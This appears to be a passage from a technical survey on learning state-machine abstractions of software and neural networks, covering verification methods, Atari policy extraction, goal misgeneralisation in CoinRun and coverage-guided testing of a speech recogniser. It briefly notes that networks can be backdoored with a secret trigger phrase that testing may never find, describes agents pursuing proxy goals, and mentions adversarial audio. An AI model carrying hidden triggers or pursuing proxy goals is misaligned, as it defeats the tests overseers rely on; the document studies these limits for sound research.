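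When a condition fails, the checker returns two successive sets of values. The method attaches them to the beginning of a recorded trace that reaches the same label, adds the result to the collection and learns a new automaton. Some failures are false alarms, because the program may never reach the values from which the checker started. A second check tries to prove that those values are unreachable, using a search depth *k* that the user chooses. If it succeeds, the method excludes them. If it cannot prove this, the method adds the behaviour anyway. A poor choice of *k* can therefore make the automaton allow behaviour that the program cannot produce, but it never makes the automaton exclude real behaviour.

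Completeness alone is easy to achieve, because a useless automaton with one state and a loop labelled "anything" satisfies all its conditions. Jeppu and colleagues therefore tested the method on Simulink Stateflow examples, controllers that engineers draw as state diagrams and a tool translates into C. The original diagrams show what a good automaton should contain. Of the 51 examples, 28 were suitable, and these contained 45 state machines to recover.

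Starting from 50 random traces of 50 steps each, the method proved every condition for 39 of the 45 state machines within its ten-hour limit. All 39 automata contained every transition of the original diagram. The first automaton was already complete for 17 of them and had gaps for the other 22. Repairing the gaps took as many as 16 rounds, in the case of part of a security system's alarm. Learning from a million random inputs without any checking produced automata for only 38 of the state machines, because the learning program crashed on the other seven, and 19 of the 38 were incomplete.

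Six state machines exceeded the time limit. For two of them, the automaton already had every transition in the original diagram, but the checker was still working through false alarms. Without the diagrams, nobody could have told these two automata from ones with real gaps.

### Why large neural networks resist the check

A neural network is also a program, so its completeness conditions are well defined, but proving them is difficult. A common type of artificial neuron passes on a positive input and replaces a negative one with zero, and a checker may have to consider both cases for each neuron. A thousand such neurons have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of cases. The neuron-merging methods described earlier are meant to reduce this number before the proof starts. Conventional code can also be too hard to check. For one Stateflow controller with many memory and array operations, the checker ran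 for ten hours without proving a single condition.

False alarms would probably be more common too. Jeppu and colleagues attribute most of their time-outs to variables with so many possible values that most of the violations the checker found could not occur in a real run. A hidden vector of several thousand numbers has far more possible values, and a region of the vector space may consist almost entirely of vectors that no input produces.

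The conditions also need a formula for every label. Such a formula is easy to write for "temperature above the threshold", but nobody has one that defines a state such as "has misunderstood the request" in terms of a language model's internal numbers. Finally, a network that steers a car changes what its own camera records next, so a proof about the car's path needs equations for the car and the road as well as the network. Even for ordinary software, Jeppu and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to programs from a different code generator.

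### Logs without a program: LAR

A water-treatment plant's behaviour depends on its control software, but also on pumps, pipes and chemistry that are hard to model exactly. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) presents LAR, a method for such systems that starts from logs. Its main case is SWaT, a water-treatment system whose logs contain 25 sensor readings and 26 software variables. For safety, the experiments used a simulator that combines a translation of the control software with equations for the water. The property to verify was that the probability of the raw-water tank eventually running too low stays below a limit.

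LAR begins with the coarsest useful abstraction, which records only whether the tank is too low. It arranges the abstracted traces as a tree and merges points whose recorded futures look alike. This produces a Markov chain, a state machine whose transition probabilities depend only on the current state. A model checker then calculates the probability of reaching the bad state. In the first chain that probability is 1, because all safe situations share the same future and even a tiny chance of running low at each step means the tank is certain to run low eventually.

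This alarm consists of a set of paths whose combined probability exceeds the limit. To test it, LAR collects new runs and counts how many follow one of those paths. With a limit of 0.2 and the settings in the paper, the test compares the hypothesis that the true combined probability is 0.25 with the hypothesis that it is 0.15. Each run that follows one of the paths multiplies the odds in favour of 0.25 by 0.25/0.15, and each run that does not multiplies them by 0.75/0.85. LAR confirms the alarm when the product reaches 19 and dismisses it when the product falls to 1/19. Six matching runs in a row would confirm the alarm, and 24 non-matching runs in a row would dismiss it.

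If LAR dismisses the alarm, it finds the arrow whose probability in the chain most exceeds its frequency in the logs. It then uses a support vector machine to separate the recorded situations in which the system took that arrow from those in which it did not, as Weiss and colleagues did for hidden vectors. The resulting boundary becomes a new yes-or-no question about the logged variables, which LAR uses to learn a more detailed chain.

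Neither judgement on the alarm can be conclusive, because LAR's users can only run the system and count the runs that match. In the original loop, the analyst has the detailed system and can work out whether it can follow a given path. A streak of 24 non-matching runs would still occur about once in a thousand tries if the paths had a probability of 0.25. The settings guarantee an error rate of at most 5% for each type of error only when the true probability is at least 0.05 away from the limit. The test also needs new runs, so someone with only an archive would have to hold back part of it.

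When the chain satisfies the property, LAR stops without testing that result and reports that the property holds if the chain is a correct model of the system. Wang and colleagues call the chain a proof obligation, meaning a claim that someone else still has to establish. They prove that the verdict would be correct with unlimited traces. With limited traces, they assume that the logs capture "enough" of the system's behaviour, an assumption that fails when there is a coverage gap.

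For three settings of the simulator, they estimated the true probabilities from long simulations and set each limit 20% above the estimate. They also checked LAR's chains by learning new chains from five times as much data, using the same yes-or-no questions.

| Setting | Estimated true probability | Limit | Probability in LAR's chain | Probability with five times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
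| 1 | 0.171 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.139 | 0.167 | 0.141 | 0.189 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.227 | 0.300 |

LAR reported all three properties as verified, and all three were true. But in the second setting, the chain learned from more data exceeds the limit, so checking that chain would have raised an alarm. In the third setting, LAR's chain understates the danger by about a third, so an engineer who reused it to check a stricter limit of 0.3 would get the wrong answer.

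The researchers always set the limit above the true probability, so every property in the evaluation was true, and a program that always answered "verified" would have scored just as well. The experiments therefore do not measure how often LAR would approve an unsafe system. LAR did find small, fairly accurate chains where two earlier learning methods found none or got a probability of 1.

The paper's appendix gives a conservative formula for how much data is needed to estimate a simple chain's transition probabilities reliably. For the 930-state chain in the second setting, estimating every probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 3,500 visits to each state, or over three million steps. LAR had 20,000 steps, and even three million would only give reliable estimates for transitions out of states already in the chain.

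### Systems that can only be queried

A sealed system that accepts any input is in some ways easier to study than an archive of logs, because the analyst can try inputs the logs omit. In 1956 Edward Moore analysed what an experimenter can learn about a machine by choosing its inputs and watching its outputs. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, give a short argument that no finite set of tests can establish that a machine matches an automaton unless the tester assumes something about the machine. If the longest test has *N* inputs, some machine behaves exactly like the proposed automaton for *N* inputs and differently afterwards, so it passes every test.

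The usual assumption is a maximum number of states for the machine. Vasilevskii and Chow independently found the W-method, which constructs a sufficient set of tests under this assumption. If the proposed automaton has *n* states and the machine may have up to *k* more, each test starts with a short sequence that leads to a known state, continues with any sequence of up to *k* + 1 inputs, and ends with inputs that distinguish the automaton's states from one another, to check which state the machine has reached. A machine within the limit that passes all the tests is equivalent to the automaton.

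With *p* possible inputs, the middle part alone has *p*ᵏ⁺¹ full-length sequences, so each extra state multiplies the work by *p*. Vaandrager and Melse mention a learned model of a FreeBSD server's network connection handling, with 55 states and 13 inputs. For this model, there are 55 × 13 = 715 combinations of opening and middle sequence if no extra states are allowed, and about 265 million if five are allowed. Five is a small allowance, since adding one yes-or-no variable to a program can double its number of states.

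A combination lock shows why the growth is unavoidable. Suppose a machine has four buttons and displays "closed" until someone enters a secret code of six presses. A wrong press returns it to the start. The lock needs six states, one for each number of correct presses entered so far. L\* would query a few short sequences, always get "closed", and propose an automaton with a single state. The lock has five more states than that, so the W-method tries all 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of six presses.

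No choice of queries avoids this in the worst case, because each failed attempt rules out one code and gives no information about the others. Entering the symbols in one unbroken string does not help much either, because each new symbol completes only one new run of six. A lock with only twelve states has a code of length 12, with 4¹² (about 16.8 million) possibilities. If each attempt were a one-minute simulated drive, finding the six-symbol code would take up to three days and finding the 12-symbol code up to 32 years.

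### How far real systems resemble locks

Few systems, however, are built to frustrate their testers. Vaandrager and Melse make this precise by assuming that every state of the machine lies within *k* steps of one that the automaton's known sequences reach, rather than by limiting the number of states. They prove that tests from the W-method with parameter *k* are also sufficient under this assumption. For the FreeBSD model with *k* = 2, the usual theory covers machines with up to 57 states, while the new result shows that the same tests cover some machines with as many as 9,309.

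Some methods that shorten the tests lose this benefit. One produces five tests for a turnstile that a coin unlocks, and these are sufficient for any machine with up to three states. Vaandrager and Melse construct a five-state turnstile that passes all five tests but behaves incorrectly on the sequence coin, push, coin, push. Each of its states is at most one step from a known state.

The assumption excludes locks, because the last state of the six-symbol lock is five correct symbols from the start. With four buttons and *k* = 2, the tests can cover machines with up to 21 states but miss this lock, which has only six. Testers need evidence about real systems, beyond the proof, to determine which sort of machine they are testing.

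The Stateflow examples provide some evidence, but it is mixed. Nobody designed them to hide anything, yet a million random inputs left gaps in half of the state machines that the learning program could process. One was an automatic transmission that changes gear only after a condition has lasted for a while, and its automaton satisfied 20% of its completeness conditions. But random inputs were enough for a scheduler that also depends on timing, and the first 50 traces were enough for 17 of the state machines.

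Timers like the transmission's resemble locks only when the tester chooses inputs blindly. The lane-keeping controller enters "hold" after two seconds without a line, which is twenty readings in a row at ten a second. A tester who tossed a coin to decide whether each reading contained a line would wait about 58 hours on average to reach "hold", while one who covered the lens would wait two seconds. Conditions in the physical world tend to persist, so sustained inputs are obvious to try. With a true lock, the tester has no reason to try one pattern of inputs before another.

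Guided search quickly found errors in the text classifiers, but it would also have missed any error that behaved like a lock. The errors it found therefore cannot show how many of that kind exist.

The reply fails altogether if someone has hidden the behaviour on purpose, for example by training a network to respond to a secret phrase. Cryptographic results show that some kinds of hidden behaviour cannot be found by any efficient method of querying.

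### Missed disagreements and unrecorded variables

Refinement splits a state only after someone finds a disagreement there. Aarts, Heidarian and colleagues illustrate this in *Automata Learning Through Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement* for a system that the analyst can query. In their running example, a user registers a name and password on a server and then logs in. If the abstraction ignores the values, all logins look alike to the learning program. When one login succeeds and another fails after the same abstract history, the server appears to act at random, and their tool, Tomte, refines the abstraction to distinguish the two. Tomte learned models of a biometric passport and an internet telephony protocol this way, without hand-made abstractions.

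But the refinement depends on observing both successful and failed logins. If every password tried happened to be wrong, every login would fail, and the coarse abstraction would look consistent. Aarts and colleagues pick the concrete values at random when they test a proposed model, and they leave open whether random selection is a good method.

LAR has the same limitation in a stronger form because it refines only in response to an alarm. Given the fifty hours of motorway driving, it would find no path on which the car strays 0.9 metres from the centre, so it would report the property as verified in the first round, with "hold" still missing. More varied driving could fix this.

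More driving cannot make up for an unrecorded variable, such as the lane-keeping system's timer. If the logs included "hold" but not the timer, LAR's support vector machine would try to separate the moments when "track" changed to "hold" from those when it did not. On a straight road the recorded offset and steering are the same in both, so no boundary can separate them. LAR would try other arrows and, if none of them worked, report failure. The method of Jeppu and colleagues would return an automaton that is complete only with respect to the recorded variables, and the switch to "hold" would still look random.

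Engineers who see such unexplained switching at least know to look for a missing variable. They get no such sign if the variable never changed during logging. If every drive took place on a dry road, tyre grip explains nothing in the data, and leaving it out of the log looks harmless until the car drives on ice.

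## Game-playing policies reduced to small state machines

Researchers often use deterministic versions of Atari games, in which the same moves always produce the same frames. If a policy, the network that chooses the player's moves, never chooses at random, it plays an identical game every time. Researchers have nevertheless built state machines from recordings of such games to explain how a policy works.

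### Rounding off a recurrent policy

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) studied recurrent policies for six Atari games. At each step, the policy turns the screen image into a list of features, uses these and its previous hidden vector to compute a new hidden vector, and uses the new vector to choose an action. Because the features and hidden vectors are continuous, the policy is almost never in exactly the same state twice. To get a finite machine, the researchers had to round off both without changing how the policy plays.

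They did this with autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a restricted middle layer. Here each unit in the middle layer can only be −1, 0 or +1. If *E* is the half that encodes a vector *x* and *D* the half that decodes it, the output is

*b*(*x*) = *D*(quantise(*E*(*x*)))

where "quantise" rounds each unit to one of the three values. The usual function for squashing a unit's output, tanh, is steepest at zero, which makes the middle value hard to learn. Koul and colleagues replaced it with 1.5 tanh(*x*) + 0.5 tanh(−3*x*), which is flat there.

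They trained one autoencoder on the features and another on the hidden vectors, then inserted both into the policy so that every vector passes through its autoencoder before the rest of the network uses it. Imperfect reconstruction can change how the policy plays, so where necessary they fine-tuned the combined network to match the original policy's action probabilities.

The combined network has finitely many states, so its play can be recorded in a table with one row per state and one column per observation symbol. Koul and colleagues ran the network and recorded each rounded state, the rounded observation that followed, the next state and the action. The table defines a Moore machine whose outputs are actions. A middle layer of 64 units allows 3⁶⁴ states, or about 3 × 10³⁰, but in Pong the network used fewer than 400. A standard minimisation algorithm then merges states that the table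 does not distinguish, and merges observation symbols that have the same effects. One Pong machine shrank from 373 states and 372 symbols to 3 states and 10 symbols, and still won 21–0.

The method recovered the exact minimal machine in 11 of 12 attempts on three artificial tasks, where researchers could check the result against a known machine.

A policy that plays well mostly visits good positions, so its play provides narrow training data. For the Atari games, Koul and colleagues therefore let the policy play for a random number of steps and then made it choose actions at random 30% of the time, which they found made the autoencoders more robust. But they used this noise only in the autoencoders' training data, and built the table from the combined network's own play.

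### The missing fire button

Koul and colleagues tried four combinations of autoencoder sizes for each game. The ranges below cover all four.

| Game | Original policy's score | Score with autoencoders inserted | Score after fine-tuning | States in the minimal machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 24–33 |
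| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 |

In four games, the state machines lost little or no score. The Breakout machines scored about half as much as the original policy, and the Space Invaders machines lost between 21% and 43% of the original policy's score. Koul and colleagues attribute both losses to "poor reconstruction on some rare parts of the game". In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board of bricks. The original policy does this, but the machine doesn't, and the game times out. They give no comparable example for Space Invaders.

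These moments were most likely present in the training data but rare and badly encoded, though the paper does not report how often they occurred or rule out that they were absent. "Poor reconstruction" fits either explanation, because an autoencoder would also do badly on vectors it was not trained on. Some of the moments were probably in the data, since the original policy gets past the first board and the fine-tuning used recordings of its play. They could still be badly encoded because the fire press is one step in a long game and training minimises the average error, so an autoencoder that garbles this step is hardly penalised. The noisy runs may not have added many examples. A player that moves at random 30% of the time will usually lose the ball before it clears a board, so only runs in which the noise started late are likely to have reached this point.

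The extracted Moore machine, however, contains nothing after the fire press. Its table records only what the combined network did, and that network never reached the second board. An encoding error at one stage therefore led to unvisited states at the next. Comparing the machine with the combined network would not reveal this, because their scores are identical (423 each, for example). The problem shows up only in a comparison with the original policy, which scores 773.

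### Two readings of Pong

In the small Pong machine, a given observation symbol always leads to the same next state, whatever the current state. Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy is purely reactive, meaning that it chooses each move from what is on the screen and needs no memory. But three years later, in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) found that a Pong machine can ignore the screen altogether.

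They had noticed that minimisation merges situations that look quite different to a person, so they worked with the larger, unminimised machines. They looked for decision points, which are states where the next state depends on the observation. Then they tested whether each decision mattered, using a procedure they call functional pruning. It removes the branches at a decision point one at a time, from least to most used. Whenever the machine would have taken the missing branch, it takes the most frequent one instead. If the score holds up, the branch stays out. Otherwise, the procedure restores it.

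Danesh and colleagues built two machines for each of seven deterministic Atari games. Before pruning, the 14 machines had between 0 and 102 decision points each. After pruning, none had any, and no score had fallen. A machine without decision points plays a fixed sequence of moves whatever appears on the screen. The result was the same for policies trained with R2D2, a stronger algorithm that scored around 51,000 on Space Invaders instead of 1,820.

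After the researchers collapsed the long unbranched sequences in one of the Pong machines, it had a single decision point, which it reached once per rally and which led into one of three loops. The machine was branching on a very slight difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, and it still won every point with only one of the branches left. A heat map of the pixels that influenced the choice highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, so an observer would naturally but wrongly conclude that the policy was tracking the ball.

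Both readings can fit the recordings because a deterministic game produces the same recording every time it is replayed. Suppose the recording shows the frames *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₜ and the policy responds with the moves *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₜ. A "clock" policy makes move *a*₅ at step five regardless of the frame, while a reactive policy makes it whenever it sees *o*₅. As long as no frame recurs with a different move, the two policies play the same game. If the ball were shifted a few pixels at step 500, the clock policy would make the same moves, but the reactive policy might move the paddle differently. The recording doesn't include the shifted ball, so it is compatible with both policies and with any other response to the shift.

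Minimisation makes the evidence that a policy reacts only to its current observation look stronger than it is. One of Danesh and colleagues' Pong machines has 383 states and 369 observation symbols before minimisation. With about one symbol per state, a rule that maps symbols directly to moves is easy to find. The full transition table would have about 141,000 cells, one for each pair of state and symbol, and most must be blank because each replay fills the same ones. Both papers cite a 1959 minimisation method designed for incomplete tables, which can merge two states unless their filled cells conflict. Merging can even create decision points that the policy never faced in the recorded play. One Boxing machine had 1,274 states and no decision points before minimisation, and 19 states afterwards, all of them decision points.

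The pruning result has a similar limit. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that some fixed sequence of moves works in any deterministic game, but argue that it is still informative that the trained networks branch on observations without any strategic need. Their point is fair as far as the score goes. But a pruned machine is a different policy, kept because it scores as well as the original, so it doesn't show what the original network would do if the ball were nudged. Koul and colleagues' noisy runs are better evidence of that, because they contain the network's responses to positions it would not normally reach. Neither paper reports testing the machines against such responses.

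Danesh and colleagues also pruned machines for three simple control tasks with some randomness, and there some decision points remained. The machines for balancing a pole on a cart and for swinging up a jointed arm kept two decision points each, while those for landing a spacecraft kept 184 of 195 and 230 of 249. Observations matter in these tasks because the same moves do not always work.

Stochastic versions of Atari games pose a different problem. When Danesh and colleagues recorded policies playing them, the state sequences from different episodes overlapped somewhat but were mostly disjoint. They suggest two explanations. The rounding may be too fine or otherwise inadequate, so that it gives different codes to situations the policy treats alike. Alternatively, the policy may have memorised many separate move sequences and may respond to a new situation by following the nearest one. In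 either case, a machine built from one batch of games would lack most of the states in the next.

### Two goals that fit the same training levels

Varied recordings can still leave policies indistinguishable if the important condition never varies. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

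The researchers then tested the trained agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, avoiding obstacles as competently as before. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy under distribution shift keeps its skills but appears to pursue a goal other than the one rewarded in training. "Get the coin" and "run right" lead to the same behaviour in every training level. A state machine built from those levels could label its last state "reached the coin" or "reached the end", and more traces from the same levels would not help to choose between the labels.

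The number of coins collected is a weak test of which goal an agent has, because a coin often lies in the agent's path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues allow for accidental success by calculating how often an agent would touch an invisible coin.

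Moving the coin shows that the agent's goal is not the coin, but it doesn't show whether the goal is to go right or to reach the wall. To separate these two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of the same network had learned different proxies for the coin. Each altered level can only separate policies that would act differently in that level.

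In another experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This choice is consistent with the training data, in which the target was always both yellow and a line.

A little of the right variety in training can make a large difference. Langosco and colleagues' agents went for the coin far more reliably when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But the amount needed varies. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, agents kept relying on the location until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

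### Altered Atari games

Atari games are closed programs, so Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, altered them by overwriting the console's memory during play. In ordinary Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can return the ball by watching either the ball or the opponent. In one altered version, the opponent stands still after hitting the ball. Although the opponent does nothing to exploit the agent, agents trained on the ordinary game with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, fell from an average score of 16.0 to −12.6. PPO agents trained on the altered game scored 18.1, so it was not too hard for them to learn. Human players scored −13.7 on the original and −12.2 on the altered version, though Delfosse and colleagues tested only a few people per game.

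*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to six learning algorithms and 32 variations of 17 games. Most of the variations should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The table compares PPO with IMPALA, an algorithm designed to train on many machines at once. Each score is the average of the middle half of the runs.

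| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, altered | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Breakout: all bricks red | 391 | 413 | 303 | 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped at the edge | 31 | 39 | 33 | 11 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 | 1,158 | 11,514 | 8,252 |

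Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, is the most instructive game. The IMPALA and PPO agents score nearly the same on the original version. When the cars stop in the road, IMPALA does slightly better and PPO mostly fails to cross. When the cars stop at the edge, PPO improves and IMPALA loses two-thirds of its points. The original scores do not predict either result.

PPO scored lower than on the original game in 26 of the 32 variations and higher in the other six. In 18, its score fell by more than half. The researchers ran 30 episodes of each version, so they looked for failures about equally hard in familiar and altered conditions, which is necessary to test the claim about unseen regimes. The results support the view that surprising failures are more common under altered conditions, at least for agents trained on a single fixed game.

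The size of the effect is harder to judge, because the researchers chose the alterations. For their comparison with people, they picked one variation for each of 15 games, looking for variations where most agents did worse and where they expected people to do at least as well as in the original game. People improved on 13 of the 15, while even IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10. This selection would make the gap between people and agents larger than a random set of changes would.

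A lower score can also reflect a change in the game more than a change in the agent's behaviour. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey and can earn points on the way by punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys and the falling coconuts reduced PPO's score from 13,525 to 0. The agent may have behaved much as before but had no monkeys to punch. In the 2024 experiments, PPO scored 0 on this version even when trained on it, so the zero does not show a failure to transfer. It suggests that the original score came from something other than reaching the joey, which someone who saw only that score might not have guessed.

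The way an agent represents the screen affects which changes disrupt it. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. Recolouring hardly affected these agents, and those that used decision trees lost less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 selected variations. Most gameplay changes still caused large drops. An agent that receives an object list cannot depend on colour, but in Pong the list still contains the opponent's position.

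More recent software makes such tests much easier to run. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote over 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly. Researchers can, for example, move the ladders in Kangaroo, which the memory method could not do. The team trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games and tested them on modified versions without further training. Performance again dropped overall, over a wider range of changes, and improvements were rare. They also warn that policies do not transfer directly between independently written simulators of the same game, because small differences in implementation or random numbers are enough to disrupt them. A state machine recorded in one simulator may therefore misdescribe the same policy in another, even when a person would notice no difference between the two games.

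## A speech recogniser tested by the coverage of its internal states

In the game experiments, people chose every change to the conditions. A program could make such changes automatically if it had a way to choose which ones to pursue. DeepCruiser, a program by Du and colleagues, uses the state abstraction for this. It alters speech recordings and keeps the altered versions that take a speech recogniser into parts of the diagram that earlier tests did not reach.

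### A grid with three dimensions out of 2,048

The recogniser was DeepSpeech 0.3.0, an open-source recurrent network from Mozilla that turns English speech into text. Its word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong, was 11% on a standard set of clean recordings. Its hidden state is a vector of 2,048 numbers. Du and colleagues ran the network on a random fifth of its training recordings and saved about 44 million hidden states, or about 90 billion numbers.

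A grid over all 2,048 dimensions would have far too many boxes. The researchers therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They kept the first three components and built a grid spanning the recorded range of each. They considered k-means clustering too slow for data on this scale. The training recordings visited 553 of the 1,000 boxes when each component was divided into 10 intervals, and 263,106 of the million boxes when each was divided into 100.

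Du and colleagues want tests to cover the visited boxes to check what the network learned, and the unvisited boxes to find defects in behaviour that training never exercised.

### Five ways to count coverage

DeepCruiser has five coverage criteria, each a rule for measuring how much of a defined set of states or transitions a test set has visited.

| Criterion | What it counts | What mainly raises it |
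|---|---|---|
| Basic state coverage | The share of training boxes that the tests visit | Repeating training behaviour |
| *k*-step state boundary coverage | The share of unvisited boxes within *k* grid steps of a training box that the tests visit | Leaving training behaviour |
| Basic transition coverage | The share of training arrows that the tests follow | Repeating training behaviour |
| Input space coverage | The kinds of input that the tests supply at training boxes, relative to the number that training supplied there | Repeating training behaviour |
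| Weighted input coverage | The same, but each kind of input counts according to how many of its usual outcomes the tests reproduce | Repeating training behaviour |

Suppose the training recordings visit boxes A, B, C and D and follow five arrows: A to B, B to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. A test recording then goes from A to B to D to E, which no training recording visited. The test visits three of the four training boxes, so basic state coverage is 75%. It follows one of the five training arrows, so basic transition coverage is 20%. If E is one of eight unvisited boxes that lie one step from the training boxes, one-step boundary coverage is 12.5%.

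The arrow from B to D adds nothing to either coverage score, although training never followed it. Basic transition coverage counts only arrows that training followed, and boundary coverage counts only boxes. A new arrow between two boxes seen in training is an unvisited transition, like the lane-keeping car's switch from "hold" to "correct". A search guided by either criterion would not keep a recording just because it contains such a transition.

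The weighted criterion also gives no credit for transitions unseen in training. If a sound at B led to C in 80% of training cases and back to B in the other 20%, a test that goes from B to C on that sound adds 0.8 to the count, and one that goes from B to D adds zero. Input space coverage can give credit for some novelty. Du and colleagues describe it as covering the inputs that training supplied at each box, but their formula also counts new kinds of input at a box seen in training.

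In 2019, Du, Xie and colleagues replaced the two input criteria with weighted versions of state and transition coverage in *DeepStellar*. By default, boxes and arrows used often in training count for more. The weights can be inverted to favour rarely used ones, but those never used in training still have zero weight.

### The test loop

DeepCruiser starts with a queue of 100 recordings, called seeds. In each round it takes a recording from the queue, applies one of eight transformations at a random strength, and runs the recogniser on the resulting variant. If the word error rate exceeds a threshold, DeepCruiser records the variant as a failed test. If the transcription is good enough and the variant raises coverage, DeepCruiser adds it to the queue and may alter it again in a later round. It discards all other variants.

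The transformations add white noise, shift the pitch, change the speed, change the volume, filter out high or low frequencies, even out loud and quiet passages, or trim silence from the ends. All of them should leave the words intelligible, so a variant has the same correct transcription as its seed and nobody has to listen to it. Testers call such an expected relation between the outputs for two inputs a metamorphic relation. To preserve it, Du and colleagues chose mild settings and allowed at most one change each to a seed's volume, speed and clearness.

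The choice of transformations limits which regimes the loop can reach. Every test is one of 100 recordings with some noise added or the pitch shifted. No combination of the eight transformations can produce a new sentence, a real regional accent, or a second person talking over the first. If overlapping voices put the recogniser into a separate regime, DeepCruiser will not find it, however long it runs. L\* avoided this problem with the text classifiers because it could try every character after every state, but there is no complete list of sounds to try.

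A tester could easily add a transformation that mixes in a second voice, but someone would then have to decide what the correct transcription is, so the check would no longer be automatic. The easiest transformations to check are those that least change what the speaker said.

The loop also never continues from a failed test. This keeps it from adding more distortions to a recording that the network already gets wrong, but any box that it can reach only through a failed test stays unvisited.

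### Twelve hours of testing

Du and colleagues ran the loop, guided by basic state coverage, for 12 hours on each of four grids. The last column below gives the approximate number of boxes gained.

| Intervals per component | Boxes visited in training | Coverage by the seeds | Coverage after 12 hours | Boxes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 553 | 26.1% | 43.2% | 95 |
| 20 | 3,291 | 20.1% | 40.5% | 670 |
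| 50 | 40,589 | 12.3% | 36.2% | 9,700 |
| 100 | 263,106 | 5.5% | 28.4% | 60,300 |

Basic state coverage counts only boxes that training visited, so every gain in the table comes from those boxes. The researchers left the other four criteria, including the one that rewards going outside those boxes, for future work. The experiment therefore shows that the program can spread 100 recordings over more of the known diagram, but it provides no evidence about regimes unseen in training.

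There is less evidence on defects. The generated recordings had a higher average word error rate when the grid was finer. Du and colleagues give no count of failed tests, and they did not run the same loop without coverage guidance, so their results don't show how many of the errors were due to the guidance.

They also made 10,000 random variants of 100 recordings that the network had transcribed perfectly. The variants that shared the fewest boxes with their seeds tended to have the most errors, and they call this a strong correlation. In the 2019 experiments, Du and colleagues made a similar comparison using the same version of DeepSpeech. The correlation between shared boxes and differences in the transcript was −0.52 with 10 intervals and −0.41 with 80, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation. These correlations are moderate, and heavier distortion could produce them by changing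 both the hidden states and the transcript. They also come from comparing single recordings with their seeds, so they don't show that a test set with higher coverage finds more faults.

A finer grid can give worse results. On DeepCruiser's finest grid, more than 85% of variants overlapped with their seeds by at most a tenth, although the researchers had chosen the transformations so that both would sound the same to a person. Du and colleagues later used this overlap to detect adversarial recordings, which an attacker has altered very slightly so that the recogniser transcribes them as a chosen command. Their detector has a synthetic voice read the transcript aloud, then compares the paths that this reading and the original recording take through the grid. With three components and 10 intervals, it scored 89% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. With 80 intervals it scored exactly 50%, probably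 because hardly any two recordings shared a box.

### What the projection hides

Using finer intervals also does not recover the directions that principal component analysis has discarded. A network with only two hidden values, *u* and *v*, can show the problem.

Suppose that *u* and *v* vary independently in the training recordings, both with a mean of 0, and that their standard deviations are 5 and 0.1. Their variances are then 25 and 0.01, so the first principal component is the *u* axis, which accounts for 25/25.01, or 99.96%, of the total variance. An analyst would reasonably keep *u* and drop *v*. Suppose also that *u* ranged from −15 to 15 in training and the analyst cuts this range into five equal boxes. The middle box runs from −3 to 3 and holds about 45% of the training states if *u* follows a bell curve.

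Suppose a change in conditions produces the hidden state (0, 4), which is 40 standard deviations from typical values on the *v* axis. The projection reduces it to *u* = 0, the exact centre of the most familiar box. The tests have already reached that box many times, so state coverage does not rise, and neither does boundary coverage. The state (16, 0) is only 3.2 standard deviations out, but it falls outside the recorded range and counts as new. Cutting *u* into a thousand slices would make no difference, because *u* = 0 would still fall in a slice visited during training.

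The network may still depend heavily on *v*. If the next layer computes *u* + 50*v*, the two values matter equally in training, because 50*v* also has a standard deviation of 5. In the new state, 50*v* is 200. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much they vary, but a direction that varies little can still have a large effect on the output.

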